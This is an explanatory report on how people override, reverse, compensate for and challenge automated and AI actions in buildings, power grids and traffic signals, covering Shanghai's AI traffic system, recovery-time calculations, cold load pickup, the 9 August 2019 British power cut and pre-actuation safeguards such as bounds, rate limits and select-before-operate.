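# Overriding, undoing and appealing AI actions in buildings, power grids and traffic systems

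## How AI acts through buildings, grids and roads

Buildings, power grids and road junctions run mostly on automatic control. A thermostat turns on a boiler, a relay opens a circuit breaker, and a roadside cabinet changes the traffic lights, all without a person approving each action. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this operational technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* defines it by its ability to detect or directly cause changes in the physical world, and lists building automation, transportation systems and industrial control as examples.

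Most equipment in buildings, power grids and traffic systems follows rules that engineers wrote. AI, meaning here software that has learned its behaviour from data or from trial and error, is a more recent addition. It forecasts demand, picks temperatures, times signals and drives cars. When it makes a mistake, a room may already be cold or a street already jammed before anyone looks at the decision. A person's remaining options depend on how a command travels from software into the physical world, and on how far it has got.

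### The control loop

Almost all automatic control works by feedback, in which the system acts, measures the result and adjusts. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. A sensor takes a measurement. A controller, which is a device or a program, compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a circuit breaker or a signal lamp, carries out the command. The physical process responds, and the sensor measures again.

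A heated room might have a setpoint of 21 °C and a measured temperature of 19 °C. The simplest useful controller opens the radiator valve in proportion to the gap, u = K(r − y), where u is the valve opening, K a constant that the installer picks, r the setpoint and y the measured temperature. If K is 25 percent per degree, the valve opens halfway, then closes to a quarter open when the room reaches 20 °C. The room responds more slowly than the valve, so an occupant who corrects a bad setpoint still has to wait for the air and walls to warm or cool.

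On a power grid, a comparable quantity is frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down slightly. A speed sensor on a turbine detects the drop, a controller called a governor computes how much more power to supply, and a valve admits more steam or water. This takes seconds and ordinarily involves no AI.

At the junction of Songhu Road and Zhengtong Road in Shanghai, near the Wujiaochang shopping district, right-turning cars used to get in the way of cyclists going straight on. *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (周, 2026), a report in the newspaper Jiefang Daily, describes a right-turn signal introduced to fix this, which normally stays dark and turns red when the queue of cyclists grows long. Cameras and roadside devices are the sensors, the queue length is the measurement, the lamp is the actuator and the traffic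 is the process. Unlike the radiator, the lamp works only through drivers who see it and obey.

Engineers also stack control loops, so that a slower outer loop sets the target value and a fast inner loop holds to it. In a large office block, for example, hundreds of room controllers may follow setpoints from one central program. AI can be used in either loop, or outside them, only supplying information to the people who run them.

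### Three roles for AI

An advisory AI system produces a forecast, a ranking or a proposed action, and a person decides whether to act on it. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in the control room of a high-voltage grid, is an example. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE, the tool searches for ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It presents several plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the operator chooses which one to carry out, if any.

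Advice from AI also has physical consequences, often because of work people don't do. If a model ranks a failing transformer low on the maintenance list, the crew works on other equipment and the transformer goes unrepaired.

In the setpoint role, the AI sets a target and a conventional controller runs the equipment to meet it. For example, a program might raise a building's chilled-water temperature from 6 °C to 8 °C to save electricity, and the existing controller would adjust the pumps and valves to reach the new temperature. In traffic systems, the AI writes a timing plan, which is the schedule of greens and reds that a roadside controller executes. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, reports that an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks over several steps) from the Beijing company ZKBRAIN can generate 200 such plans within 50 seconds in pilot zones.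 One safety advantage of the setpoint role is that engineers can build the conventional controller to reject absurd values. But switching off the AI does not by itself restore the old target, and the last one it set may stay in force until somebody changes it.

Direct command removes that layer, so the software's output goes straight to the equipment, as an instruction to brake or open a breaker, for example. Driverless cars come closest to this in everyday life. When a robotaxi stops in a live lane, the AI has stopped it. For the grid, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends full automation for jobs that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing loads within milliseconds or halting a spreading failure. This recommendation does not show where AI already has such autonomy. Protective relays have long used fixed rules to trip breakers in fractions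 of a second.

Systems that produce the same output can give people different amounts of control. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who supervises an automatic system and can interrupt it. A driver sees no difference between a timing plan that an officer has approved and one that took effect automatically. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop a bad plan, because approval comes before the plan takes effect, while interruption usually comes after. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries also address human approval in their 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

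Language models can also play a less direct role by helping engineers design controllers. Nosrati and colleagues describe them as an aid to engineers, not a replacement. A mistake made during design may surface much later, in a controller that nobody thinks of as AI.

### One action, from decision to review

Suppose the right-turn signal on Zhengtong Road wrongly turns red because the software has counted parked bicycles as a queue. The decision occurs when the program classifies the queue as too long. The program then sends a command to the signal controller. Actuation follows almost at once, when the lamp lights. The physical effect takes a little longer, as cars stop and back up along the road. The delay then affects people, as a courier delivers late, a bus misses its slot, and perhaps an ambulance loses a minute. Any review happens days or weeks later, when somebody looks at the data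 or a driver complains.

An override is a person's command that stops or replaces an automatic controller's command. It is most useful before the equipment carries out the controller's command. In a fast system, the override nearly always comes later and can only shorten the effect. For example, if an officer switches off a traffic signal after forty seconds, it has already affected drivers for those forty seconds.

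Reversal means returning the physical system to its state before the action. A traffic light can be changed back immediately, but the queue it caused may need several signal cycles to drain. Drivers' lost time cannot be recovered, so the only remedy is compensation, a later action or payment that makes up for an irreversible effect. For example, the controller might give the delayed road a longer green light on the next cycle, while a shop whose frozen stock thawed in a power cut would want money.

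A challenge is an affected person's demand that somebody review, correct or remedy the action after it has taken effect. It can succeed completely without any physical change, for example if the police admit the error and raise the queue threshold.

Overriding an AI's action, reversing it, compensating for it and challenging it can each happen without the others, though everyday speech calls them all "undoing" a decision. A building manager who finds a flat overheated in the morning and resets the temperature has overridden the AI. When the flat returns to normal by noon, the action has been physically reversed. A tenant whose medicine spoiled overnight still needs compensation, and will have to bring a challenge to get it if the manager denies that the heating was at fault.

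### Why a refused loan is a poor model

Much of the familiar thinking about appeals against automated decisions concerns loans, benefits and jobs. A refused applicant usually has a dated letter, an institution to write to and a file in their name. The money stays where it was during the appeal, and a successful appeal can often deliver most of what was withheld. Decisions in buildings, grids and roads differ from these in degree, since a family can also lose its home while waiting for a benefit appeal.

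Infrastructure systems seldom notify people of changes. A driver at a red light cannot tell whether it is ten seconds longer than usual, or why. 人民網's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, describes an exception in Beijing, where a driver's phone announced that the green light ahead had been extended by 10 seconds and that the car would probably get through. The message went to a driver who benefited, but the people with reason to object were on the cross street, where the red presumably lasted longer.

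Often no single decision can be identified. A signal on a 90-second cycle goes through 960 cycles a day, and 1,800 such junctions go through about 1.7 million. Thousands of small adjustments may together harm a street even if none would look wrong alone, and the operator may not be able to pick one out afterwards. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. One expert's statement is thin evidence about a whole industry, though the expert would have reason to know.

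AI systems also leave no time to object before they act. In Shanghai, a new signal plan used to take one to two weeks to reach the street, as 杨 (2026) reported in the Xinmin Evening News, but the AI system now sends plans out in real time. Although the delay left drivers stuck in jams and was never meant as an objection period, it gave colleagues a chance to spot mistakes before a plan took effect.

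### How far adoption has gone

Shanghai's police began piloting an AI traffic system in March 2025. At first it reported congestion when cars had only stopped for pedestrians, so the police compiled more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up at junctions and retrained it. By police figures, alert accuracy then rose from 84.4 to 96.7 percent, which would leave about one alert in thirty wrong. The system covered 360 junctions by the end of 2025, and Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) gave a target of 1,800 by the end of October 2026. In July 2026, *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reported more than 1,200.

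| Account | Junctions | Main roads | Areas | Official rise in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 杨, January 2026 | 360 | not given | not given | 12.9% at junctions |
| 新华社, July 2026 | over 1,200 | 15 | 5 | 4.1% at junctions, 14.3% on main roads, 12% across areas |
| 周, December 2026 | over 1,800 | 21 | 6 | 11.9% at junctions, 13.4% on main roads, 10.6% across areas |

The system's role varies by location. At Wujiaochang, it diagnosed the congestion and recommended wider cycle lanes, and the traffic police then decided the signal plan. Elsewhere, it issues plans in real time, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether an officer approves each one.

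The speed gains are official claims. The 12.9 percent gain reported in January rests on data from an unnamed navigation company, which showed speeds rising from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h. That is an increase of 12.2 percent, although averaging the gains junction by junction could explain the difference. The rise from 4.1 percent in July to 11.9 percent in December is harder to explain. If the measure stayed the same and the first 1,200 junctions did not improve further, the 600 junctions added later would have needed gains of more than 27 percent. A change of method seems likelier, but none of the articles mentions one. The articles also don't describe a comparison group of junctions without the AI.

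On Zhengtong Road, the police widened and repainted the cycle lane as well as adding the right-turn light. Alerts about conflicts between cars and cyclists in the evening peak fell from over 300 a day to between 20 and 30, but there is no way to tell how much of the drop was due to the light and how much to the wider, repainted lane. No outside evaluation of the Shanghai deployment seems to be public.

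Other research gives some reason for caution about large reported gains. AI controllers do very well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports an average delay of 27.22 seconds per vehicle in medium traffic, 46.3 percent less than the 50.69 seconds under fixed timing. Ordinary signals that respond to detected vehicles averaged 41.52 seconds. Gains on real streets have been smaller, at least for max-pressure control, a family of mostly rule-based algorithms that favour movements with long queues behind them and room ahead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) reports that most studies of this method still rely on simulation, and that large, long field trials are scarce. In one test at a Jerusalem junction, max-pressure control cut travel time by about 4 percent compared with the earlier fixed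 timing. Because the algorithms and junctions differ, comparing the two percentages does not show how much of the benefit is lost between simulation and street.

Beijing's scheme is much smaller. It has AI signals at 19 junctions, and the congestion index fell by about 19 percent, according to 人民網's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026).

On high-voltage grids, AI still mostly advises human operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI decision support in transmission control rooms was "still in its infancy". In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its operators. Some newer agent systems are also limited to advice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the grid assistant GAIA "remains explicitly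 advisory" and that human dispatchers make the final decisions. AI will become more closely involved. Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In October 2026, though, the uses Wilden cited at utilities were forecasting demand and setting maintenance priorities, and uneven or unauditable output was holding back wider use.

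In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI will gradually displace human labour, deepening reliance on it and leaving "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time ...". They worry about reversing adoption as well as single commands, since an operator that has built its systems around AI may find it too expensive to stop using it. This is a forecast, and the report's preface explains how it could happen without measuring whether it is happening.

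Shanghai is a small example of the mechanism. A veteran officer told Xinhua that most of the force used to spend the morning peak at bottlenecks, adjusting the lights by hand. Those officers now do other work, which the city reasonably counts as a benefit, but it also leaves fewer people at the junctions on an ordinary morning who are used to changing the signals themselves.

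## Which physical effects can be undone, and how fast

An officer at a junction or an operator in a control room can stop a bad command, but how much of its effect they can undo depends on the equipment. If a controller opens the wrong circuit breaker and cuts power to a block of flats, an operator who notices can close it again in seconds. The block's freezers and hot-water tanks then take an hour or more to return to temperature. Restoring power cannot reverse injuries that happened during the outage, such as a wrist broken in a fall on the dark stairs.

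Override, reversal and compensation therefore take very different amounts of time. Closing the breaker is quick because a command is only a signal. The freezers take as long to cool again as their compressors need to remove the heat, and the wrist may take months to heal.

How much repair is needed after a wrong command depends on the time to harm, which is the time between the command and the first irreversible damage. If the command cuts power, food in a full freezer can keep for several hours, but a patient at home on a ventilator with a flat backup battery may have only minutes. Closing the breaker after half an hour would save the food but would be far too late for the patient.

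### Five classes of reversibility

Developers of AI agents face a version of this problem when an agent edits the wrong file or deletes a database record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Reading a database |
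| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table that the user can delete again |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Changing access rights or the state of physical equipment |
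| R4 | Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Sending information to outsiders |

People can use the classes to help decide which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. The classes do not measure how bad an action is, since even a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Exact restoration, the R1 class, has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the change must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. No one outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that operators can read but cannot load back into the system meets only the first requirement.

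Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. Sufi then reviewed the 31 again, largely by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and moved all but one to classes that are harder to undo. A co-author's AI-assisted review is weak evidence about the true number of R1 tools, but it shows how much the label depends on assumptions, such as who may have seen a change and who can reverse it.

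Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery tests, and the most useful results concern work that someone else did after the agent's mistake. In one test, an agent edited a text file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original file exactly, but erased the other person's work in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

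A database test went wrong in the same way. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also destroyed the row. The recovery appeared to have succeeded because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. With Git, a program that tracks versions of code, a command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed a newer change by a human contributor and left the agent's in place.

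These were small tests on synthetic files. Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often an undo goes wrong. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a system can look the way it did before without having recovered safely.

### From files to equipment

None of the tests involved a valve, a breaker or a traffic light, but part of the result still applies because controllers store their settings as data. For example, a building manager who reloads last week's temperature schedule to undo an AI's changes will also erase the correction a technician made on Tuesday for a flat with a newborn baby.

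On a power grid the same mistake could kill someone. If a repair crew has started work on a line since the AI switched it off, putting every switch back where it was would send current into the line they are touching. Grid operators use locks and work permits to prevent this, and an automatic undo function would have to respect them.

The requirement about authority also applies directly. A night porter who can see that the heating is wrong but has no password for the control system has to wake someone who has one.

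A full record of the earlier state is much rarer in the physical world than in a file system. A building's sensors may log the air temperature in each room, but not the heat stored in the walls and furniture. It is even rarer that no outsider has acted on the change. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the effects of a traffic light cannot be exactly undone once a driver has braked in response to it.

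Even a perfect record of the earlier state would not be enough to undo a physical effect. A program can restore an old file in milliseconds, but returning a room and its walls to 24 °C takes energy, time and spare equipment capacity. The room also keeps warming while people argue about what to do, whereas a damaged file does not change. Some physical processes do recover unaided. For example, an overheated room cools overnight, and a traffic queue drains after the rush hour.

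Waghmare and Sufi put all changes of physical state in R3. This is a sensible default for an agent that has no information about the equipment, but it puts a corridor lamp in the same class as an oil refinery. They acknowledge that R3 combines different kinds of cases. For physical equipment, a class is of little use without a recovery time, which engineers can often estimate before the controller goes into service.

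### Compensating transactions

Database designers worked on irreversible steps long before AI agents existed. In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. If a bank's computer fails halfway through a transfer, the database cancels the half that went through, and no other user sees it. This works well for changes that take milliseconds, but a transaction that runs for hours locks data that other users need, so they have to wait.

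*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between these steps. The database system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did finish.

Suppose a program books a flight, finds that the hotel is full, and cancels the flight. The seat is free again, but in the meantime another traveller may have found the flight sold out and paid more for a different one. Because a saga lets others carry on while it runs, they can see its unfinished steps and act on them. A compensating transaction, such as cancelling the flight, can't undo the effects on those people.

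When a physical control action fails partway, the system nearly always has to compensate for the steps that worked, because no operator can hide a half-finished action from the people it affects. Suppose an AI moves a neighbourhood from an overloaded transformer to one with room to spare. It turns down the electric-car chargers, connects the neighbourhood to the second transformer, and then disconnects it from the first. If the final switch jams, the program has to reverse the earlier steps, normally starting with the most recent. It disconnects the second transformer before turning the chargers back up, so that the extra load does not arrive while the neighbourhood is still connected to both transformers, which was meant to be temporary. The cars can catch up on charging later in the night, but that does not help someone who has already left for work with a half-empty battery.

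Compensation in the physical world can also fail in ways that database designers seldom have to consider. The second switch may jam too, or the grid may have no spare capacity when it is time to restore power to the chargers. Some steps, such as releasing water from a reservoir in a dry summer, have no compensating action. It makes sense to put such a step last, after everything it depends on has succeeded.

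### How long a room takes to recover

Restoring a room's temperature can take much longer than withdrawing the command that changed it. In a simple example, a building's AI wrongly switches off the cooling in a room at 24 °C when it is 35 °C outside. The room warms towards the outside temperature, quickly at first and then more slowly as the gap narrows. Engineers describe the speed with a time constant, the time in which about 63 percent of the gap closes. Heavy walls make it longer, and in this example it is 20 hours.

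If E is the temperature at which the room would eventually settle, the time it needs to get from T₀ to T₁ is

t = 20 · ln((T₀ − E) / (T₁ − E)) hours.

With the cooling off, E is 35 °C. The room therefore takes 20 · ln(11/7), or about 9 hours, to reach 28 °C.

The manager then notices and turns the cooling on at full power. The override takes a second. Suppose that running the air conditioner for days in the same weather would bring the room down to 20 °C, so E is now 20 °C. Getting from 28 back to 24 °C takes 20 · ln(8/4) = 20 · ln 2, or about 14 hours. Recovery takes about 1.5 times as long as the warming did because the room was 11 degrees from E when it started warming, but only 8 degrees from the new E when it started cooling.

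Spare cooling capacity greatly affects recovery time. A machine that could bring the room down to 10 °C would do the same job in about 5 hours. One whose limit was 24 °C would bring the room closer to that temperature but not reach it until the weather changed.

Noticing early also helps. After two hours the room has reached only about 25 °C, and the original machine can restore it in a little under five hours. But if the room holds medicine that must not get warmer than 25 °C, the time to harm is 20 · ln(11/10), or about 1 hour and 54 minutes. A manager who checks the system every two hours may be too late to protect the medicine, even though the room will recover completely.

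The model is crude. It treats the air, walls and furniture as one lump, but air cools much faster than concrete, so people in a real room would feel better long before the walls had cooled back down. It also keeps the outside temperature at 35 °C for a day and a night. A cool night would shorten the recovery, while heat from people and computers would lengthen it.

### How long a junction takes to recover

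Traffic recovers by a similar rule. For example, one approach to a junction might normally have capacity for 1,200 vehicles an hour. A faulty signal plan halves the green time, which cuts capacity to 600. After 20 minutes, somebody restores the old plan.

If 900 vehicles an hour arrive, 300 an hour more than can get through, a queue of 100 has built up by the time the plan is fixed. The junction then has room for 300 an hour more than arrive, so the queue clears in another 20 minutes. At 1,100 arrivals an hour the same fault leaves a queue of about 167 vehicles, and only 100 an hour of spare capacity to clear it. That takes 100 minutes. In general,

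clearing time = length of fault × (arrivals − reduced capacity) / (normal capacity − arrivals).

Traffic is only 22 percent heavier in the second case, but drivers lose five times as much time in total, about 167 vehicle-hours instead of 33. If arrivals reach 1,200 an hour, the queue does not shrink until traffic falls. Each minute sooner that an override happens therefore saves more delay at a nearly full junction than at a quiet one. With 1,100 arrivals an hour, restoring the plan after 10 minutes instead of 20 would cut the clearing time by 50 minutes.

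An officer could also speed up the recovery by taking green time from the cross street. Raising the capacity to 1,300 vehicles an hour would clear the longer queue in 50 minutes. However, this would shift some of the delay to drivers on the cross street, whom the original mistake had not affected.

Real queues can be worse than the formula suggests, because a long one may reach back to the previous junction and block traffic that was not heading for the faulty signal. Drivers who see the jam or hear of it from their phones may instead take another road.

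### Why power has to come back in stages

An operator can at least restore the old setting immediately in a room or at a traffic junction, but doing so on a power grid can cause a second failure.

Thermostats switch electric heaters, air conditioners and fridges on and off, each on its own cycle. If 1,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt heater that runs a third of the time, about 333 heaters are on at any moment, and together they draw about 1 megawatt (MW). During a winter power cut, all the homes cool down. When the power returns, nearly every heater switches on at once and together they draw about 3 MW, a jump in demand that engineers call cold load pickup.

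Bu, Dehghanpour and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration*, measure cold load pick-up as a ratio, R = Pᵤ/P_d, where Pᵤ is the demand when power returns and P_d is what demand would have been without the cut. In the example, R is 3. Utilities can measure Pᵤ directly but have to estimate P_d, so Bu and colleagues trained a model to estimate it from the weather and earlier demand, using about four years of smart-meter readings from over 10,000 homes in the American Midwest. The consequences of cold load pick-up they list include overloaded transformers, low voltage and failed attempts to restore power.

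The surge has two phases. According to *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), motors starting up and transformers magnetising cause a very high current for a few seconds. The thermostats then keep demand high for minutes to hours, initially at several times the normal level. Bai, Maharjan and Wang warn that the initial current can trip fuses and automatic switches, which interrupts the restoration or prolongs the outage. According to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020), a cut as short as 10 minutes can have these effects.

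Schneider, Sortomme and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating the Magnitude and Duration of Cold Load Pick-up* that demand on a local line after an outage can exceed its normal peak and, in extreme cases, damage equipment. They suggest restoring the line in sections.

For planning, *Repair and Resource Scheduling in Unbalanced Distribution Systems using Neighborhood Search* (2018) assumes that a reconnected area draws twice its normal load for one hour. In a small example, three areas normally use 1, 2 and 3 MW, and the transformer that feeds them can carry 8 MW. Reconnecting all three at once would draw 12 MW. If the crew reconnects the 1 MW and 3 MW areas first, those areas draw 8 MW. An hour later their load has fallen to 4 MW, and the crew can reconnect the third area, which draws another 4 MW, so all three have power after an hour.

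Starting with the two smaller areas would leave too little capacity for the largest area an hour later, though it looks more cautious because they draw only 6 MW at first. They would still be using 3 MW by then, and the largest area would add 6 MW, bringing the total to 9 MW, one more than the transformer can carry. The crew would have to split the largest area up or turn something off. *Optimizing restoration of distribution system during cold load pickup situations* (Jadid, Kazemi and Yousefi) finds that the order of reconnection has a large effect on the total time, and proposes a search method for choosing it.

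Crews regularly deal with cold load pickup, the surge in demand when power returns after an outage. Megaproject, a trade publication, listed it among the constraints on restoring power after a winter storm left about 91,500 customers in Louisiana without electricity in January 2026. A wrong command from an AI, a relay or a person can produce the same surge, possibly without a power cut. For example, an AI that turns off thousands of air conditioners to save electricity on a hot afternoon could overload the local network by letting them all restart together.

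### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

In August 2019, more than a million customers in Great Britain lost electricity. They had it back within 45 minutes, but some of the trains and factories that depend on the grid took far longer to recover. This was a failure of conventional automation, in which relays, turbine controllers and train software acted on thresholds and rules that engineers had set. None of the official investigators describes any AI in the chain of events.

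The Electricity System Operator (ESO) balanced supply and demand for the whole country. According to ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London at 16:52:33, and protective equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second. Some small generators disconnected, as the ESO expects after such a strike. The Hornsea offshore wind farm and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station then unexpectedly lost output at almost the same moment. Frequency fell so fast that more small generators shut themselves off. This brought the total loss to 1,481 MW, more than the 1,000 MW that the ESO's automatic backup could cover.

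The backup stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz, below the normal 50. About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down, and the frequency fell to 48.8. Nobody could have brought the lost generators back in time. Instead, relays on the local networks cut off customers, which brought demand closer to the remaining supply. According to the energy regulator's investigation, Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the relays disconnected 892 MW and 1.15 million customers.

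Frequency was back at 50 hertz by 16:57, less than five minutes after the strike. The customers waited longer, because local network companies are not allowed to reconnect anyone after such a cut until the ESO tells them to. Adding demand too early could pull the frequency down again and set off more relays. The ESO gave its instructions area by area between 16:58 and 17:16, and the last customers got power back at 17:37.

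Two companies belonging to UK Power Networks restored supply before the first instruction to reconnect. The ESO lists supply in their eastern area as restored at 16:56, before the frequency had fully recovered. Ofgem traced the early reconnections to the way the companies had configured their operational systems, and concluded that reconnecting early could have jeopardised the recovery. The grid remained stable, but the companies had restored the earlier state correctly at the wrong time.

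#### Why the trains stayed where they were

The railway's overhead lines kept their power almost everywhere. But 29 trains of two modern types shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 hertz, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). The frequency stayed below that level for about 33 seconds. Drivers restarted seven of the trains with a battery reset, but the other 22 needed a technician to come out with a laptop.

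Drivers could restart only the trains that still had the old software version. Siemens, the manufacturer, had noticed that drivers could use the battery reset to clear any lock-out, including one that protected against a dangerous fault. A driver who wanted to get moving might send power back into a damaged component and start a fire. Siemens therefore changed the software so that only a technician could clear some lock-outs, including the one for low supply frequency, and only after finding the cause.

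The reasoning is sound for a burnt component, which stays burnt after the lock-out, but not for a dip in frequency. The lock-out triggered by the dip was apparently meant to stop the train's power converter from interfering with signalling circuits, and that danger passed as soon as the frequency recovered. The Office of Rail and Road judged that an automatic reset would probably have caused the least disruption without adding risk, and Siemens accepted that the dip should not have triggered a permanent lock-out.

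The new rule also meant that one event required many call-outs. Most permanent lock-outs come from a fault in a single train, which one technician can deal with. But every train on the grid receives the same frequency, so all those with the new software stopped together. Eighteen technicians set out at once, too few for the number of trains, some of which were hard to reach. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, in some cases by walking along the track. An AI model that controls hundreds of buildings or vehicles could cause simultaneous failures in the same way. A recovery plan that relies on technicians' visits should state how many sites can fail at once before the visits take days.

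The reported numbers differ. The ESO had earlier reported about 60 stopped trains, half of which needed a technician. The Office of Rail and Road gives 30 in its conclusion but 22 elsewhere, and Ofgem also gives 22.

#### Recovery after the grid was stable

| Affected system | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| High-voltage line hit by lightning | About 20 seconds |
| Grid frequency | Under 5 minutes |
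| Electricity supply to customers | Up to 45 minutes |
| Rail services | Up to a day or more |
| Oil refinery | Several weeks |

When the grid frequency fell, the refinery's own safety systems detected the drop and shut the plant down to protect it, and restoring full operation took several weeks (Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, 2020). The committee's review, conducted jointly by government, the regulator and industry, also reported major rail delays into Sunday 11 August, but the Office of Rail and Road wrote that full service was back within 24 hours.

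Backup equipment kept other effects short. Four hospitals lost their grid supply and switched to their own generators. At one water company, booster pumps failed to switch over automatically and 3,000 customers had low pressure, but within half an hour only about 180 still did. The same dip in frequency disrupted one site for a few seconds and another for several weeks, depending on what equipment each owner had installed and how its safety systems were set to restart.

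The rail network recorded 371 cancelled services and 14,428 minutes of delay, and the only remedy left for passengers was money. Those who arrived 30 to 59 minutes late could claim back half the price of a single ticket, and those delayed by an hour or more could claim the full price. The companies behind the wind farm and the power station agreed to pay £4.5 million each into an industry redress scheme, and the two network companies that had reconnected customers too early paid £1.5 million between them.

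## Limits, delays and approvals before a command takes effect

Designers put checks between the AI and the actuator to catch wrong commands before the equipment carries them out. Some limit how far or how fast the AI can move a setting, while others hold a command until a second message, a simulation or a person confirms it. Most of these checks are older than AI, and they also guard against careless people and faulty software.

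### Bounds and rate limits

A hard bound is a minimum or maximum that a controller enforces regardless of the command it receives. An office's controller might limit summer setpoints to between 20 and 24 °C. If the AI sends 28 °C, the controller uses 24 °C instead. The office may still get stuffy, but someone can fix that the next morning without lasting harm.

A rate limit restricts how much a setting can change in a given time. It should be strict enough that people can intervene before the change does harm. Suppose a storeroom's contents spoil if the setpoint drifts 3 degrees, a porter checks it every four hours, and the porter then needs an hour to reach someone with the password. A limit of 0.6 degrees an hour gives them the five hours they may need.

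Engineers at Google used a hard bound and a rate limit together when they let a learning controller run the fans and water valves on a server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, give the rule for each new command, which the controller sent every 30 seconds:

new setting = max(u_min, min(u_max, old setting + v)), where −Δ ≤ v ≤ Δ.

Here u_min and u_max are the ends of the safe range, v is the change the software wants and Δ is the largest change it may make in one step. If a valve's range were 20 to 80 percent and Δ were 2 percentage points, the valve would need at least 30 steps, or 15 minutes, to cross that range. Lazic and colleagues took the safe range from past operating records. Where no records exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They limited the step size because large changes may wear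 out the hardware, but the limit also gives people time to notice a mistake.

A rate limit can also slow down corrections. If it applies to everyone's commands, a person who finds the valve wrongly set to 80 percent also needs 15 minutes to bring it back to 20 percent. Applying the limit only to the AI avoids this delay, but a person in a hurry could then jolt the equipment.

Limits on commands do not guarantee acceptable results, because the same command can have different effects in different weather. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. It had to respect 59 limits on its commands and another 24 on the measurements that followed, such as temperatures and flow rates. The software could guarantee that it obeyed the limits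 on commands, but it had to rely on predictions to keep the measurements within theirs.

### Minimum on and off times

Large machines wear out if they start and stop too often, so engineers set a minimum time between switches. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the AI system could not turn a chiller, a machine that cools water for air conditioning, on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, it had to predict whether the remaining chillers could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

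This kind of limit protects the machine but can make a mistake harder to correct. If a controller wrongly switches off a chiller and the minimum off time also applies to the operator, the building may go without that chiller for two hours. Engineers have to decide in advance whether an emergency justifies the extra wear from restarting early.

### Select-before-operate

A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so limiting its range would be useless. Grid control systems often split a switching command into two messages instead, a method known as select-before-operate. The first message from the control centre selects one breaker and one operation, such as opening it. The substation device checks that it can carry out the operation and confirms the selection. The control centre then has a short time, typically seconds, to send a matching operate message. If that message names a different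 breaker or arrives too late, the device does nothing. Common grid protocols such as DNP3 and IEC 61850 support this method but also allow direct commands that need only one message.

Select-before-operate catches garbled messages and some slips, such as a click on the wrong breaker. It does not check whether opening the breaker is a good idea. A program can also send the select and operate messages almost instantly, so a person can object only if the designer makes the program wait for them before it sends the operate message.

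### Predicting the result first

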